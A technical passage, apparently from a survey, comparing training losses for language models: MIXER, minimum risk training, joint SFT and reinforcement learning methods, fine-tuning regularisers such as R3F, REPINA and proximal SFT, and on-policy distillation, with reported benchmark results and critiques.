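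The hybrid students also had lower entropy than students trained on soft labels alone, so sharpening might explain their results instead, as with MixCE. But Wang and colleagues report that changing the temperature or adding general regularisation did not consistently match the mixture. Giving hard labels more weight where the teacher was confident raised the average slightly, to 53.8, and reversing this rule made results worse.

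The fixed mixture also scored 1.43% higher on average than on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own rollouts, and used about a tenth of the training compute. The two methods can be combined, because the mixture changes the targets while on-policy distillation changes the prefixes. On the student's own prefixes, hybrid labels did better than soft labels.

### MIXER: likelihood first, then a score for the whole output

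Ranzato and colleagues wanted to correct both the prefixes and the word-level loss. Their loss is the negative expected reward of an output that the model writes itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)]$$

The reward $r$ can be any score, such as BLEU for translations or ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that appear in the summary. Such scores have no useful gradient with respect to the words, so training uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model samples an output, and training raises the probability of each sampled token if the final score is better than expected and lowers it otherwise. A small regression model predicts the expected score from the model's hidden state.

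On its own, REINFORCE never worked in their experiments. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words almost never writes anything that scores well, so it has nothing to reinforce. MIXER, short for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce, therefore starts with maximum likelihood and hands over gradually:

1. Train with teacher forcing for 20 epochs (complete passes through the data), or 25 for translation.
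2. For five epochs, use teacher forcing for all but the last $\Delta$ tokens. The model writes those itself and trains on them with REINFORCE. The best $\Delta$ was 2 for summaries and captions and 3 for translation.
3. Let the model write $\Delta$ more tokens, train for another five epochs, and repeat until it writes the whole output.

With the summary "Council rejects plan to close library, which stays open", the model would at first generate only the last two words, then the last four. It would have to continue from the wrong opening "Council approves" only in the final stages, after it had trained on finishing summaries from correct openings. Combining the two losses without this gradual extension also failed.

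The models were small recurrent networks that generated text greedily. The table shows ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other tasks.

| Task | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| German–English translation | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

Unlike the token-level losses, MIXER trains the model on its own prefixes. But it also trains directly on the evaluation score, and these results do not separate the two effects. On translation, scheduled sampling achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain without using the score. On headlines, the score mattered much more. A model trained for ROUGE-2 scored 5.8 on BLEU, lower than the 8.2 for maximum likelihood. A model trained for BLEU improved on both measures, scoring 9.3 on BLEU and 15.1 on ROUGE-2, so its gains were not merely an artefact of one metric.

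Training on a score also limits what the model can learn about its mistakes. The false summary "Council approves plan to close library, which stays open" shares six of the reference's eight word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 score is 0.75. The accurate summary "Town's library saved after councillors vote down closure" scores zero. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, REINFORCE would train the model towards the false summary.

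### Minimum risk training and the likelihood term

Minimum risk training follows the same principle, with a cost in place of a reward. It compares several sampled outputs for the same input, as opposed to comparing one output with a predicted score. For a set of samples $S$ with costs $c(y)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} = \sum_{y \in S} \tilde{p}(y)\, c(y) \qquad \tilde{p}(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)}$$

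Suppose the model writes three summaries with relative probabilities $\tilde{p}$ of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and costs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The risk is 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.55. The update for each summary is proportional to $\tilde{p}(y) \times (\text{risk} - \text{cost})$, which gives +0.070, −0.025 and −0.045. Training raises the probability of the one summary that is better than average, including any steps in which it recovered from an early error. This method reduced hallucinations in Wang and Sennrich's translation models.

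The loss has weaknesses that explain why developers often add a likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

If all three summaries are equally bad, the model learns nothing from the risk, but the likelihood term still trains it on the reference. The risk also depends only on the samples' relative probabilities, so it would stay the same if all three became ten times less probable and the model moved that probability to unscored text. Finally, a model can exploit flaws in the cost, and the likelihood term penalizes it for moving far from real summaries. If $\gamma$ is too large, however, the loss is close to SFT again.

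### Joint SFT and reinforcement learning losses

Interest in these mixtures returned with reasoning models, which write out long solutions to problems with checkable answers. A common reinforcement learning method for these models is GRPO, in which the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, often eight, and earns a reward of 1 for each correct one. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of each correct solution with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of each incorrect one with a weight of 0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the rewards provide no training signal.

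Joint losses use reference solutions to fill this gap. In the simplest form,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\mu)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

The methods differ mainly in how they set $\mu$. Yu and colleagues describe CHORD, which moves from SFT to reinforcement learning on a fixed schedule, and AMFT, which learns the balance during training. SRFT sets its weights according to the model's entropy. BRIDGE separates the two signals by letting SFT change only small added modules.

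Some other methods choose between SFT and reinforcement learning for each problem. HPT uses SFT when every attempt at a problem fails and GRPO otherwise, while ReLIFT collects the problems that the model cannot solve and alternates reinforcement learning with phases of SFT on them. TRAPO resembles MIXER because it applies a supervised loss to the beginning of a reference solution and reinforcement learning to the model's continuation. Prefix-RFT also has the model continue partial reference solutions. LUFFY adds complete reference solutions to the group of attempts that GRPO compares.

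Many of the papers that introduced these methods reported better results than the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that faulty baselines explained much of this advantage. They traced the problem to two bugs in widely used training software:

- To save memory, developers often process a batch in several parts and add up the gradients. With one common setting of the DeepSpeed library, only the gradient of the first part reached the optimizer. If a batch had eight parts, the model ignored seven eighths of it.
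- Some programs averaged the loss within each part and then averaged those averages. A token in a part with 100 answer tokens therefore counted 100 times as much as a token in a part with 10,000.

Correcting both bugs raised the average score of an SFT model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 54.0, and correcting the first alone raised it to 53.4. The first bug did not affect the joint methods, because their code did not use DeepSpeed. The SFT baseline in SRFT instead used a tenth of the other papers' learning rate, and better settings raised its score from 48.3 to 53.8.

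Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected sequence with the published results for the joint methods. All the models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same 46,000 mathematics problems.

| Training | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of GRPO | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 |
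| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

SFT alone nearly matched the best joint method on mathematics, and the full sequence beat that method by 3.8 points. SRFT remained ahead on the other benchmarks, which test science and general knowledge. The sequence with 50 steps of GRPO needed just over half as much computation as LUFFY.

With Llama-3.1-8B, which learned much less mathematics in pre-training, the gap was far larger. On five benchmarks, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7 and the best joint method scored 21.5. Limozin and colleagues explain that under a joint method, the model has to learn the mathematics while most of its attempts still fail and earn no reward. After a separate SFT stage, Llama was already earning about 60% of the possible reward when reinforcement learning began.

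Exposure bias is not a reason to prefer a joint loss over SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In both approaches, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own prefixes, and SFT supplies solutions that the model could not have found. MIXER was also largely sequential, since it trained with maximum likelihood for 20 or more epochs before using any reward.

In the same comparison, the Qwen model scored 24.6% on GPQA after SFT on mathematics, which is about the 25% expected from guessing on its four-choice science questions. After subsequent reinforcement learning, also only on mathematics problems, it scored 40.6%. This training could hardly have taught the model science, so the knowledge had probably survived SFT and the model had only become bad at using it.

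The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 90.0 on MATH-500, a common set of competition problems, after ordinary SFT on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on shorter solutions with dynamic fine-tuning, and it scored 68.2. The two groups used different sampling temperatures and length limits, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

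The corrected comparison covers only mathematics training and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it does not rule out joint losses. Limozin and colleagues note that a joint stage might still help after a proper SFT stage, a combination that none of the published methods used. SFT also does not always prepare a model well for reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues cite studies of models that process images and text in which SFT helped later reinforcement learning when the base model was weak and harmed it when the model was already strong. They also report that reinforcement learning often works better from an earlier SFT checkpoint than from the one with the best score.

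## Regularisers that hold fine-tuning near the pre-trained model

A pre-trained model is already useful, so these regularisers limit how far fine-tuning can move it by adding a penalty or a cap to the SFT loss. They are meant to prevent representational collapse and forgetting, though the best known, R3F, is only loosely connected to the pre-trained model. Training still uses gold prefixes, so the library summariser doesn't learn to continue from "Council approves".

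### From trust regions to SMART

A gradient shows which small change to the weights would lower the loss, but it is a poor guide to large changes. Trust-region methods therefore lower the loss while limiting how much the model may change in one step. Aghajanyan and colleagues start with a limit on the hidden vectors. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the vector for input $x$ and $p(f_\theta)$ is the distribution of these vectors over all inputs, each step should solve

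$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(p(f_\theta)\,\|\,p(f_{\theta+\Delta\theta})\big) = \epsilon$$

Even an exact solution would let the model drift far over many steps. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so 1,000 steps in the same direction can produce a million times the divergence of one step. A limit of one millionth of a nat per step would then allow about 1 nat in total.

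Nobody can directly compute the distribution of the hidden vectors, so Aghajanyan and colleagues work with the model's output probabilities instead. They build on an earlier method by Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, which adds two penalties to the loss. (This is not the group that studied error amplification.) Let $q_\theta(x)$ be the output probabilities for an input with embeddings $x$, and let $\mathrm{KL}_S$ be the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences:

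$$\text{smoothness: } \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}_S\big(q_\theta(x),\, q_\theta(\tilde{x})\big) \qquad \text{trust region: } \mathrm{KL}_S\big(q_\theta(x),\, q_{\bar\theta}(x)\big)$$

The smoothness penalty depends on the worst change to the input embeddings that alters no entry by more than 0.00001. To find that change, the training code adds random noise and then takes one gradient step that increases the divergence. In the trust-region penalty, $\bar\theta$ is a running average of the model's earlier weights.

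The smoothness penalty compares the model's outputs on two inputs under the same weights, so it does not limit how far the model moves. The trust-region penalty does, by comparing the outputs of the current weights with those of a running average of the weights on the same input. This average starts at the pre-trained weights, but for most of training their share of it falls by about 63% every 1,000 updates, so the penalty has no fixed reference point.

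Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with each penalty removed in turn. The table shows accuracy on MNLI and RTE, where the model must predict whether one sentence follows from another, and the average over these and three other tasks.

| Training | MNLI | RTE | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 63.5 | 84.2 |
| Trust-region penalty only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 86.1 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 86.5 |
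| Both (SMART) | 85.6 | 71.2 | 86.6 |

Most of the average gain comes from RTE, which has only about 2,500 training examples, and either penalty alone produces nearly all of it. Because the two penalties are so different, they probably help there for a general reason, such as less overfitting or more stable training. In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu, Katiyar and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated methods for fine-tuning BERT on few examples and found that their benefits shrank considerably once the basic training procedure was sound.

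### R3F as an algorithm

Aghajanyan and colleagues drop the trust-region penalty, keep the smoothness penalty and replace the search for the worst input with random noise. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the model normally on the input and gold prefix, and compute the task loss.
2. Add noise to every number in the input embeddings, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ or a uniform distribution between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The paper uses $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ throughout.
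3. Run the model again on the noisy embeddings, and compute the symmetric KL divergence between the clean and noisy predictions.
4. Multiply this divergence by $\lambda$, add it to the task loss and update the weights.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R3F}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}_S\big(q_\theta(x),\, q_\theta(x+z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the noise. If the summariser gives "rejects" and "approves" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on the clean input but 0.5 each on the noisy one, the divergence at that position is 0.1 ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.04 nats.

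R3F requires two forward passes and one backward pass. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes, so they put R3F at 4 forward passes, compared with 3 for standard fine-tuning and at least 6 for SMART. But in Facebook's *Source code for pytext.models.r3f_models*, gradients flow through both the clean and the noisy computation, so the single backward pass takes about twice the usual compute. This brings R3F closer to 6, and by the same reasoning SMART would also need more compute than Aghajanyan and colleagues count.

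### What the noise can do

Noise of this size should have almost no effect, because the divergence is proportional to $\sigma^2$ when the noise is small. If noise of 0.1 changed the predictions by 1 nat, noise of 0.00001 would change them by only about 0.00000001 nats. For summarisation, the penalty is also multiplied by a $\lambda$ of at most 0.1. The example command that Aghajanyan and colleagues published with their code uses 16-bit arithmetic, in which adding 0.00001 to any number above about 0.03 leaves it unchanged.

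The penalty may instead work through dropout, which sets a random share of the model's activations to zero during training (10% in the experiments). Facebook's code runs the model twice without resetting the random number generator, so the two passes would normally drop different activations. This difference alters the computation far more than the noise does, and it probably causes most of the measured divergence.

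*R-Drop* (2021) uses this effect deliberately. It runs each example twice with different dropout and penalises the symmetric KL divergence between the two predictions, without adding noise to the embeddings. The paper reports substantial improvements in fine-tuning RoBERTa-large and BART, the models that Aghajanyan and colleagues used. R3F may therefore help for a different reason from the one its derivation gives.

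### R4F and the appendix derivation

R4F adds spectral normalisation to the output layer. It divides the layer's weight matrix $W$ by its largest singular value, so that when the hidden vector changes, the scores move no farther than the hidden vector does.

Aghajanyan and colleagues say that R4F cannot be applied to text generation, because they treat the whole generator as $f$ and only the softmax, which has no weights, as the output layer. One could instead normalise the matrix of output vectors $u_v$ by dividing it by its largest singular value. But if that value were 20, every score would shrink to a twentieth of its original value, and the pre-trained model's predictions would become almost uniform before fine-tuning began.

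R4F is meant to control the hidden vectors through the outputs. This requires that small output changes imply small hidden changes. Capping how strongly $W$ stretches changes guarantees only the converse, that small hidden changes cause small output changes.

An appendix to the paper tries to prove the reverse. It assumes that the output layer is a fixed linear map and uses the change-of-variables formula, which relates the density of a vector before and after such a map. Because normalisation keeps the determinant of $W$ at or below 1, the derivation concludes that

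$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{hidden vectors before} \,\|\, \text{after}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{outputs before} \,\|\, \text{after})$$

The formula applies only if $W$ is square and invertible, but a classifier typically maps about 1,000 numbers to two or three scores. If $W$ is invertible, the two divergences are equal whatever the size of $W$, because the determinant that accounts for the change in volume cancels, so normalisation has no effect. If $W$ discards information, the divergence can only stay the same or shrink between input and output, so the inequality is in the wrong direction.

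In the earlier example, the first number of each hidden vector encodes the topic (politics or sport), and the second encodes sarcasm. If the output layer depends only on the first number, fine-tuning can set the second to zero without changing any output. The divergence between the outputs before and after fine-tuning is then zero, but the divergence between the hidden vectors is infinite, and no probe can still detect sarcasm. Spectral normalisation would not prevent this loss of information, because the output layer's largest singular value is already 1.

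Even if one accepts the inequality, there is a further gap, because it compares a model before and after an update, while R3F compares predictions for $x$ and $x+z$ under the same weights. A model that gave identical predictions for every input would be perfectly smooth and incur no R3F penalty, although it would have lost everything it learned. The pre-trained weights do not appear in the loss in Facebook's code. Smoothness may still discourage large updates and so keep a model near its starting point, but that needs experimental evidence. In probing experiments, R3F preserved useful vectors better than standard fine-tuning in one paper and slightly worse in another.

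### R3F on classification and summarisation

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large ten times on each of seven GLUE tasks. The median accuracies and correlations, averaged over the tasks, were 88.2 for well-tuned standard fine-tuning, 88.1 for SMART, 89.2 for R3F and 88.8 for R4F. On film reviews, however, R3F had a lower median than standard fine-tuning, 96.2 compared with 96.9.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" predicts larger benefits from R3F and R4F when a model is fine-tuned in one language and tested in others, because drifting from the pre-trained representations could damage its knowledge of those languages. On XNLI, a test in 15 languages, R3F raised average accuracy from 80.9 to 81.2, and R4F raised it to 81.4. But English accuracy rose by the same amounts, 0.3 and 0.5 points, and Swahili accuracy fell by more than a point with either method.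 The results therefore show a small general improvement and no particular protection for the other languages.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" added the R3F penalty to the usual loss when fine-tuning BART for summarisation. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores and includes PEGASUS, a model pre-trained specifically for summarisation, for comparison.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | Gigaword | Reddit TIFU |
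|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 38.27 | 35.70 | 15.89 |
| BART, standard fine-tuning | 44.16 | 39.29 | 24.19 |
| BART with R3F | 44.38 | 40.45 | 30.31 |
| PEGASUS | 44.17 | 39.12 | 26.63 |

These were the best published results in 2020. The gains were 0.22, 1.16 and 6.12 points, so one dataset accounts for most of the improvement. (The paper's text describes the Reddit gain as four points, which roughly matches the lead over PEGASUS instead.)

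Reddit TIFU, a collection of personal stories with short summaries by their writers, is by far the smallest of the three datasets, with about 40,000 examples. A regulariser should help most when there is little data. But size cannot explain the whole pattern, because Gigaword has nearly 4 million examples and gained more than CNN/DailyMail, which has about 300,000.

If R3F works by preserving what BART had learned, it should help most where pre-training helps most, but its gains only partly fit this pattern. Judging by BART's lead over the transformer without pre-training, pre-training added 8.3 points on Reddit TIFU, 5.9 on CNN/DailyMail and 3.6 on Gigaword. This is consistent with R3F's large gain on Reddit TIFU, but R3F helped more on Gigaword than on CNN/DailyMail.

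A weak baseline is at least as likely an explanation. BART and PEGASUS were almost equal on the news datasets, but BART was 2.4 points behind on Reddit TIFU, so standard fine-tuning may have gone badly there. The listed settings also give 200,000 updates for both Reddit TIFU and Gigaword, which means many more passes over the much smaller Reddit dataset. If the baseline trained for as long, it could have overfitted severely, leaving a lot for any regulariser to correct. Aghajanyan and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs, so it is hard to choose between the explanations.

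### REPINA: recovering the old vectors from the new ones

Razdaibiedina and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model directly with a frozen copy of the pre-trained one. Their method, REPINA (2022), adds this penalty to the task loss:

$$\lambda \min_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_{x} \big\| f_{\text{pre}}(x) - \phi(f_{\text{fine}}(x)) \big\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that reconstructs the old vector from the new one. If the reconstruction is accurate, fine-tuning has changed the form of the information without destroying it. The set $\Phi$ of allowed functions determines which changes are penalised. If it contains only the identity function, the penalty keeps the new vectors close to the old ones. If $\phi$ can be a small neural network, the vectors can also shift, rotate or change in other ways that the network can undo.

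In the sarcasm example, when $\phi$ is the identity function, the penalty per text is 2,500 for the harmless shift of 50 but only 1 for erasing sarcasm. If $\phi$ can be any linear function with a constant, the penalty for the shift falls to zero, while the penalty for erasing sarcasm is still 1 because nothing in the new vectors indicates which texts were sarcastic.

A very powerful $\phi$ would weaken the penalty, because it could memorise the training texts and reconstruct vectors whose information has been lost. Razdaibiedina and colleagues used a two-layer network as $\phi$ and applied it to the model's final vectors. The identity version worked better on intermediate layers. Of the layers they tried in BERT-large, the 5th was most effective for small datasets and the 20th for large ones.

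They compared the methods on 13 classification tasks, limiting the largest datasets to 10,000 training examples. The averages in the first two columns exclude runs that failed to learn.

| Fine-tuning method | Average of 13 tasks | Without SciTail | With 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2 | 82.0 | 58.0 |
| R3F | 82.5 | 82.2 | 52.4 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 83.6 | 82.7 | 72.2 |
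| REPINA, identity | 84.0 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
| REPINA, small network | 84.4 | 83.5 | 75.6 |

More than half of REPINA's advantage over standard fine-tuning comes from SciTail, a set of science questions, where standard fine-tuning scored 71.6 and REPINA about 94. Some of the standard runs probably came close to failing. Without SciTail, REPINA's advantage falls to about 1.5 points and R3F's to 0.2. A smaller experiment with learning rates tuned for each method gave similar gains for REPINA.

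The last column evidently includes failed runs, since standard fine-tuning scored only 64.7 in the same test with correct labels, where the two versions of REPINA scored 84.0 and 83.0. Much of REPINA's practical benefit therefore comes from making training more reliable. R3F did worse than standard fine-tuning when 10% of the labels were wrong. A simpler baseline adds noise of the same size as R3F's to the embeddings and trains on the original label. It averaged 83.7 over the 13 tasks, more than R3F, which also suggests that the noise is not what makes R3F work.

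REPINA's penalty ties the model to its pre-trained version only on the texts used for fine-tuning. If a summariser is fine-tuned on news, the penalty protects information in the vectors for news articles, including whether they are sarcastic. It does not directly protect the vectors for computer code, which could still change as training on news updates the shared weights. Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested only encoders, so their results provide no evidence about generators.

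### Proximal SFT: a cap on each increase in probability

More recent work returns to trust regions, but applies them to the probabilities of single tokens. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow the clipping rule of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Let $r_t$ be the ratio between the current probability of the reference token and its probability under a slightly older copy of the model:

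$$r_t = \frac{p_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})} \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(r_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big)$$

The clip function keeps $r_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The loss takes the smaller of $r_t$ and its clipped value, so the lower limit has no effect and the result is $\min(r_t, 1+\epsilon)$. A token whose probability has risen by more than $\epsilon$, usually 28%, has no gradient. If the token "rejects" starts with a probability of 0.3, training stops raising it directly once it passes 0.384.

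In the main experiments, the training code splits each batch of 256 examples into eight groups, makes one update per group and then refreshes the old copy to match the current model. Immediately after a refresh, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the same as in SFT. The cap on the probability of "rejects" rises to 0.49 after one refresh and to 0.63 after two. A token that starts with probability 0.01 needs about 16 refreshes to pass 0.5. The method therefore slows learning but does not limit the total distance from the pre-trained model.

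The cap affects unlikely tokens most. A token with probability 0.9 can never rise by 28%, because its probability would exceed 1, while a token with probability 0.01 reaches the cap after an increase of 0.0028. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that clipping in reinforcement learning also fell disproportionately on low-probability tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the clipped tokens were often words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long written reasoning.

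Two instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on long solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows their averages over six mathematics benchmarks and seven others, including IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as those about format or length.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Other benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
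| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

Proximal SFT improved mathematics scores almost as much as ordinary SFT and caused far less forgetting. IFEval, which tests instruction following, accounts for about 80% of its advantage on the other benchmarks with Qwen and 60% with Llama, so the method mainly preserved that ability. When Zhu and colleagues ran ordinary SFT first, mathematics scores rose to 48.2 for Qwen and 38.4 for Llama, but IFEval scores fell to 55.1 and 33.1. Proximal SFT evidently cannot restore an ability that earlier training has damaged.

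The advantage also persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The Qwen model initially trained with proximal SFT scored 53.3 on mathematics and 73.7 on IFEval, while the one initially trained with SFT scored 52.4 and 53.9. Zhu and colleagues attribute the better mathematics score to higher entropy, which leaves the model more varied solutions to explore.

However, the learning rate explains much of the difference between SFT and proximal SFT. Zhu and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002 for SFT and 0.000001 for proximal SFT, though with different batch sizes. In an appendix, they lowered the rate for SFT and raised it for proximal SFT. The table shows the results for Qwen, with AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as the measure of learning.

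| Training | Learning rate | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.00002 | 22.1 | 54.4 |
| SFT | 0.000005 | 21.3 | 68.9 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.000001 | 19.4 | 73.0 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.000003 | 22.5 | 71.3 |

Lowering the learning rate alone recovered more than three quarters of the difference on IFEval and reduced the AIME score by less than a point. Proximal SFT at the higher rate was still slightly better than SFT at the lower rate on both tests, so the cap itself probably helps, but the comparison is too small to show how much. Zhu and colleagues also tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 88.5 on IFEval after proximal SFT and only 50.6 after SFT, but they did not report results at a lower learning rate for that model.

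Dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each token's loss by its probability, did badly on the same data. It scored 47.3 on IFEval and 10.7 on AIME 2024, slightly below the Qwen model's AIME score of 11.3 before fine-tuning. This weighting also seems to prevent a model from learning something new when the solutions are long and contain many unfamiliar words. The cap in proximal SFT restrains unlikely tokens too, but the repeated refreshes eventually let their probabilities rise.

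*Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a related limit for training that alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning. The method uses the ordinary SFT gradient inside a trusted region and clips the gradient outside it. The clipping is meant to address the risk that imitation can make a model put probability on poor outputs between the good ones, which would then appear immediately in its rollouts.

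### Fixed and moving reference models

To limit the total change, a developer can keep the old copy fixed at the starting model. When Zhu and colleagues tried this with Qwen, its IFEval score rose from 73.9 to 76.5, but its AIME 2024 score reached only 13.0. With a fixed copy, a token whose probability starts at 0.01 permanently loses its gradient once that probability passes 0.0128, so the model can hardly learn a new style of reasoning.

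A penalty is more flexible than a cap, because strong evidence in the data can outweigh it. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes its use on a model with 744 billion parameters. The training combines dynamic fine-tuning with a penalty on each reference token, computed from a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho \qquad \rho = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})}{p_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})}$$

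If the probability of "rejects" doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the penalty is 0.5 − 1 + 0.69, or about 0.19. If it instead halves to 0.15, the penalty is about 0.31. This formula estimates the reverse KL divergence from the starting model when the tokens are sampled from the model being trained. Here the tokens come from a teacher's outputs, so the penalty measures only how much the probabilities of those tokens have changed. It does not directly limit how the model divides the remaining probability between "blocks" and "approves".

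*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction for proximal SFT, whose clipping constrains updates only implicitly and sets no target for the other tokens.

Zhu and colleagues also tested SFT with a KL penalty. It scored 55.4 on IFEval with Qwen and 34.2 with Llama, barely more than SFT alone. A lower learning rate or a stronger penalty might have helped. Divergence from the base model seems to predict forgetting, so the weak result may mean that the penalty limited divergence too little. As with REPINA, a penalty computed on mathematics solutions does not directly constrain how the model responds to other instructions, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

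## Training on the model's own outputs with a teacher's corrections

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own rollouts, with a teacher model supplying the next-token distribution after every prefix. Training therefore includes prefixes such as "Council approves", which the regularisers never cover. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-v2 and GLM-5 among recent models that went through such a stage. The method often outperforms distillation on fixed texts. But a teacher can correct a student's mistake only if it can produce a good continuation from that point, and in 2026 experiments, teachers often couldn't.

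### DAgger

The idea comes from DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the imitation-learning algorithm of Ross and colleagues. For a program that learns to drive, it works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and a policy trains on the recorded views and steering actions.
2. The learner drives with its current policy. For every view it reaches, the expert records the right steering action without taking the wheel.
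3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

When the car drifts towards the verge, the expert labels steering back as the correct action, which the original recordings never showed. The expert can also take control part of the time in early rounds, because a poor policy reaches many situations that a better one would avoid.

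After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies meets the earlier bound of $uT\epsilon$ on the extra cost, up to a constant. Here $u$ is the cost of one mistake, and $\epsilon$ is the average loss of the best single policy on the states from all rounds. The guarantee depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. If even the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one for behaviour cloning.

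For text, a human expert would have to supply the next word after every prefix of every rollout. A teacher model makes this practical because a transformer can compute its predictions for all the prefixes of a finished rollout in one pass.

### The algorithm for language models

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* presents the method as generalised knowledge distillation. Each update has three steps:

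1. With probability $\lambda$, the student samples an output for each input in the batch. Otherwise the outputs come from a fixed dataset.
2. The teacher computes its next-token distribution after every prefix of these outputs.
3. The training code measures the divergence $D$ between the teacher's and the student's distributions at each position, and updates the student to reduce the average.

With $\lambda = 1$, every prefix is the student's own and the loss is

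$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

No gradient flows through the sampling, so the update improves what the student predicts after "Council approves" but does not penalise the choice of "approves" for later errors that follow from it. Training starts from a student that has already been through SFT, so that its rollouts are good enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful.

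In scheduled sampling, the target after "Council has" would still be "plan", the third word of the reference. With a teacher's corrections, the teacher predicts what follows "Council has", probably "rejected". This also removes the inconsistency that Huszár found. In the example with the strings AB and BA, a perfect teacher always gives B after an A, whatever the reference was, so a student that matches it never writes AA.

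The first experiments distilled a T5 model with 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school mathematics. For summarisation, the smallest student did better with on-policy training on 5% of the articles and no reference summaries than with ordinary distillation on the full dataset. On the mathematics problems, accuracy generally kept rising as the share of student rollouts increased beyond 25%. Because the teacher was the same throughout, these comparisons are fairly good evidence that the choice of prefixes matters.

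### Which divergence to use

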